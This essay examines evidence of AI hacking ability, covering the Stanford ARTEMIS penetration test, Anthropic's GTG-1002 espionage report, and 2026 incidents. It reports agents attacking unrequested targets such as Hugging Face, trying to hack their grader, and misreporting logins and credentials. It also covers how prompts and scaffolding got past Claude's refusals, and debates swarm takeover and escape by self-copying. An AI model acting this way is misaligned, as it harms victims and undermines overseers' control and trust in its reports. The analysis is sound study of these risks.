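When Anthropic announced the campaign, it cited its own tests, in which models' hacking ability had doubled in six months. Published scores on Cybench, a set of tasks from capture-the-flag contests, support roughly that pace. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) lists scores of 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and 55 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. At that rate, a score would double in about six and a half months, though a score of 55 percent cannot double because the maximum is 100 percent.

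The same paper reports the Stanford study that Michael Coates described to Congress. To get closer to a real intrusion than a set of puzzles would, the researchers used the live computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. They hired ten professional penetration testers for $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work. Each tester got a student-level account and a computer running Kali Linux. Several AI agents then attempted the same job from the same kind of computer.

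The researchers had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. Its supervising model keeps a task list and assigns jobs to sub-agents, up to eight of which ran at once in this test. A separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS submits it. The design resembles the framework behind GTG-1002, except that no person approved ARTEMIS's steps. A researcher did watch throughout and could have stopped it.

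The researchers ran one version of ARTEMIS on OpenAI's GPT-5 and another on a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They scored each flaw for technical difficulty and seriousness, and gave less credit for confirming that a flaw existed without exploiting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. The table shows some of the results.

| Participant | Valid findings | Difficulty | Seriousness | Total |
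|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 12.4 | 13 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (an older research agent), GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 |

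The claim that AI beat nine of ten professionals is true of the mixed version of ARTEMIS, but the GPT-5 version beat five. The mixed version placed second because of how serious its findings were, and two of the professionals scored higher for difficulty. Lin and colleagues stress that ARTEMIS can run for $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but $18 is the price of the GPT-5 version. The mixed version cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

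Other limits make the result hard to apply to espionage. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes a week or two, and ten people are too few for statistical tests. The best professional had scouted the network before the timed test began, which probably inflated the human results. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI paid for some of the work, and OpenAI contributed an unrestricted gift.

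ARTEMIS also wrongly reported that it had logged in with default passwords, because the server had answered with the code for a successful request. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once. Similar errors could explain some of the credentials that Claude wrongly claimed to hold in the GTG-1002 campaign.

### Why people discount tests

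Lin and colleagues accept much of the case against ordinary hacking tests. They argue that contest puzzles usually involve one machine and a known solution, and that tests built on published flaws lack the size and noise of a live system. Most real breaches come from reused passwords, phishing and combinations of small configuration errors, which such tests largely leave out.

The researchers' own results support the complaint about tests. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 48.6 percent inside ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent inside CyAgent, a difference they attributed to chance. On the university network, the same model beat half the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS and none when it ran inside CyAgent. The Cybench scores did not show this large difference between the two programs and understated what a model could do with good software around it, so distrust of tests is not always a reason to worry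 less.

The researchers also noted that leading models scored around 50 percent or lower on the main hacking tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that attackers were using AI frequently and successfully. They concluded that the tests miss something important about real attacks. Someone who distrusted the two companies could as easily conclude from the same gap that the attackers had relied on AI less than the companies thought.

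Tests that developers run on their own models raise a further doubt, because the developer chooses the tasks and the number of attempts. Sceptics who had seen Jason Clinton's claim about Claude Opus discredited in 2024 had good reason to wait for independent results.

A real attack avoids several of the problems with laboratory tests. Nobody designed the targets to suit the model or asked the defenders not to intervene, and the attackers wanted files rather than a high score. But an incident lacks things that a test routinely provides.

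| | Practice-network test | Stanford study | GTG-1002 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Built for the test | Live university network | Roughly 30 real organisations |
| Defenders | Usually none active | Informed, and let flagged actions through | Presumably unaware |
| People doing the same job without AI | Sometimes | Ten professionals | None |
| Failures | Counted | Counted | "Most" attempts failed |
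| Reporter | Developer or government institute | The agent's builders | The model's developer |

The Stanford study falls between the other two and arguably provides better evidence than either about finding flaws. It does not cover what GTG-1002 did after breaking in, such as sorting stolen data by its intelligence value.

### How far a report should move a sceptic

How much someone should change their mind depends on how likely they already thought the claim was and on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that Claude did most of the work in GTG-1002 with little supervision. The sceptic thinks Anthropic was 1.5 times as likely to publish such a report if the claim was true as if Claude had done much less. The report should then raise the sceptic's odds to 1.5 to 4, or 27 percent. Logs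 from an independent source that the sceptic judged ten times as likely if the claim was true would instead raise the odds to 10 to 4, or 71 percent.

These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate why a sensible person could read the whole November report and remain sceptical. Anthropic might well have published a similarly detailed report if it had overestimated Claude's part.

The same report confirmed other people in their views. Someone who began at 60 percent would have moved to 69 and probably felt vindicated. If the sceptic had mistakenly counted five accounts that all relied on Anthropic as separate pieces of evidence, each worth a factor of 1.5, the estimate would have risen from 20 percent to about 65 without any new observations.

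### Who changed their mind in 2025

Congress reacted fastest, and a House committee held a hearing 34 days after Anthropic published its report. CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* reported that the committee had called the incident "a significant inflection point" in a letter. The committee had invited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but Logan Graham testified for the company. Three other witnesses spoke about cloud security, quantum computing and investment in security firms as well as AI.

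The opening statements suggest that the incident got members' attention more than it changed their views. Representative Brecheen used it to support a warning about China that he said the committee had been giving for years. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, criticised President Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and called for a ten-year extension of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, acknowledged that Anthropic's report showed how quickly technology can change cybersecurity, then turned to the hundreds of employees that CISA had lost that year. Another Democrat, Delia Ramirez, spoke about the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI for surveillance. None of these arguments would be weaker if Claude had done 30 percent of the work.

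Attention still matters in a legislature, and a story about Chinese spies is easier for non-experts to follow than a score on the Cybench benchmark. Representative Ogles told witnesses at the House Committee on Homeland Security that eighteen months earlier the subject had been "somewhat of a niche for laypersons", and Brecheen admitted that many members felt unqualified to discuss it.

Senator Chris Murphy was the politician most visibly alarmed by the report. But his warning that AI would destroy us "sooner than we think" sounds as if he already expected serious harm and now expected it earlier.

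British officials had also taken the threat seriously before the incident. In May 2025, six months before Anthropic's report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an assessment of the threat up to 2027. It forecast that AI hacking tools would "highly likely" spread to a wider range of state and non-state attackers.

Among the specialists, Jen Easterly came closest to treating the report as evidence to weigh. She asked about Claude's part, seeking the kind of evidence that, in the worked example, would justify a ratio of ten.

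Kevin Beaumont, Dan Tentler and Yann LeCun were not persuaded, for different reasons. Beaumont mainly argued that the techniques were familiar. Anthropic agreed, so further proof that the attacks had happened would not have changed his assessment. LeCun objected to what he saw as Anthropic's motives, and a more vivid incident would presumably have made him more suspicious. He was just as dismissive of the alarm over Mythos Preview in April 2026.

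Tentler is the best test case because evidence could settle his doubt about whether Claude would do such work for attackers when it refused other people's requests. The Stanford study, published a month after he spoke, is consistent with what he had seen. Claude Code refused the researchers' task outright and found nothing. ARTEMIS met no refusals, though its mixed version ran its sub-agents on the same Claude model. Lin and colleagues concluded that the software and prompts around a model determine whether it refuses. The controlled test was more informative on this question than Anthropic's report because outsiders could compare the same model with and without the kind of preparation the attackers used.

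Tentler and Beaumont commented within days of the November report, when only Anthropic's account was available, so their comments do not show how either man would respond to the stronger evidence of 2026.

### What people cited in 2026

By the spring of 2026, some of the most experienced people in the industry were alarmed. Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told CyberScoop that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that attackers were also turning flaws into exploits more quickly (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). They were concerned about what models could find, rather than any one espionage campaign.

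Amodei made a similar choice of example. In a 2026 essay he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, and he named Mythos Preview as perhaps the "most emblematic example". GTG-1002, his own company's case, would have been an obvious alternative.

Independent testers supported him on the model's abilities. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish a 32-step simulated intrusion used by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then tested a later version of the model, which also finished a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The later version did better than the one AISI first tested, so a published result can be out of date even when the model's name has not changed.

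Policy writers relied on similar evidence. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, cited the Stanford study. It treated Mythos as one of a class of models that would probably spread, noting work by OpenAI and China's 360 Digital Security Group. In December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argued that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

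Much of the alarm in 2026 followed new evidence of what models could do under controlled conditions, although real incidents had been expected to persuade people whom tests had not. One reason is that this evidence was easier to check than accounts of intrusions. A program's maintainers can confirm whether a flaw is real, and a government institute can run its own trials.

Another reason is that the tests used stronger models than the attackers did. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the attackers in its new cases had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None had used its more powerful Fable or Mythos models, except in one case where someone extracted a model's outputs to train another. Anyone who waits for real attacks before judging what AI can do will therefore tend to judge older, weaker models.

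It is harder to say whether any of these people had been sceptics. Mandia's alarm in March 2026 would count as a change of mind only if he had doubted the danger before, and an interview about the next two years is weak evidence of what he thought in 2024.

Another place to look for an effect is developers' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Lin and colleagues wrote that developers prioritized hacking risk in these documents in response to attackers' use of AI. But the versions they cited from OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind date from April, August and September 2025. The GTG-1002 report came later, so it can't have prompted them, although earlier cases of misuse may have.

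### When tests became incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real companies during tests. The most serious break-in, at Hugging Face, happened in OpenAI's testing, and Anthropic and Meta had other cases. The old distinction between laboratory evidence and real attacks no longer held, because these tests had real victims and nobody could object that the targets were artificial.

The incidents also changed what people were arguing about. In GTG-1002, people misused a model by deceiving it into attacking targets they had chosen. In the Hugging Face case, the models chose the target, which also bears on whether developers can control what they build.

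Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident was one of two things that had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. The other was AI's growing role in building its successors. He wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He had already been warning about AI for years, but the incident helped change his view of what companies should do.

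The agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei conceded that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable group with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. Because capabilities were improving so fast, he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet is a large collection of hijacked computers that one controller directs.

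Several specialists accepted the incident but rejected the forecast of AI catastrophe. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security firm SentinelOne, told CyberScoop that the break-ins deserved to be taken seriously. But *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as complaining that people were using cybersecurity "essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He thought it was a leap from AI that can hack many things to AI that controls everything and kills everyone.

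Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, called Amodei's forecast "not a credible warning". He objected that it didn't explain how the swarm would break into so many systems, or how the botnet would survive and escape law enforcement.

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that Anthropic's best models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and exist almost only in data centres, so there was "a zero chance" of the models running in the wild.

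Tait's argument is strong against the idea that a model could escape for good, but weaker against the possibility that it could do serious damage before anybody switches it off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so they did not need to copy themselves anywhere.

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little once the machines are hijacked, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and a great deal of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and an attacker who uses an open model has to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

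Providers can restrict attackers' use of their models only if they notice it. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until six days after the compromise of Hugging Face had ended. Sabin also reports that, according to Jacob Klein, some attackers moved to open-source models after Claude's safeguards stopped them. Computing costs would still limit these attackers, but probably less if they can pay with stolen money or use stolen machines.

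Other specialists defended a more modest version of the warning. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security firm Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson, the security chief at Ivanti, thought thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause meaningful disruption.

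A demonstration by researchers at the company Calif supports part of this. They used AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which could hijack accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and pass to the users' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. This shows that AI can help people make something that spreads fast through a popular service, but people directed the work and it covered only one app.

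Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show the steps in between. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's paragraph, which moves from one break-in to the whole internet in two sentences, with only capability growth to connect them. Most of the people quoted on either side work for companies that sell security, so commercial interest explains little about who was worried.

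### Whether the quarrel moved from fact to inference

In November 2025, people disagreed about whether Claude had done what Anthropic described. In September 2026, Martin and Guerrero-Saade took it as given that agents had broken into real companies, and disagreed with Amodei about what would follow. Sabin wrote that everyone agrees AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more capable without reinventing the tactics defenders know. The narrow factual dispute over whether agents can carry out a real intrusion by themselves had largely ended.

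The quality of the evidence probably explains this better than the passing of time does. Outsiders had separate accounts of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim and the developer, but they have only Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, so people who doubt Claude's share of that campaign have had no new reason to change their minds. A person can reasonably believe that agents broke into Hugging Face unaided and still doubt that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work a year earlier.

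The apparent shift may also come partly from comparing different people, Tentler and LeCun with Martin and Guerrero-Saade. Journalists covering a forecast also naturally ask for opinions about the future. The agreement Sabin describes is older than it looks, since Graham and Coates had both told Congress much the same in December 2025.

Factual disputes over new incidents have continued. In November 2026, the security specialist David Kennedy said that an AI-driven attack had got past a company's two-factor authentication, stolen its data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) noted that the incident remained unverified. As with GTG-1002, readers had a dramatic account from one informed source and no means of checking it, though by then an attack that fast seemed less implausible.

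Amodei and his critics agree on the need for independent review of AI companies, which would help with such cases. The first step in his plan is for the companies to give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. The specialists who spoke to Johnson also complained about the lack of federal oversight and truly independent review. Evaluators inside Anthropic in September 2025 might have reported on GTG-1002 as a more neutral party, provided that their remit covered misuse by customers as well as the company's own models.

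Officials have meanwhile kept issuing warnings that go beyond what the incidents establish. *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (Associated Press, 5 December 2026) reported that Britain's spy chief had told the world to prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption". She also urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep people involved in all key decisions.

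Amodei's forecast is more specific, and its deadline falls between March and September 2027. People may still disagree by then about whether he was right. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security firm iVerify, told Sabin that the useful question was what "take over" means in practice. If a swarm hijacked a million home routers and held them for a month, Amodei could reasonably say his warning had been sound, and Martin could just as reasonably reply that nobody had taken over the internet.
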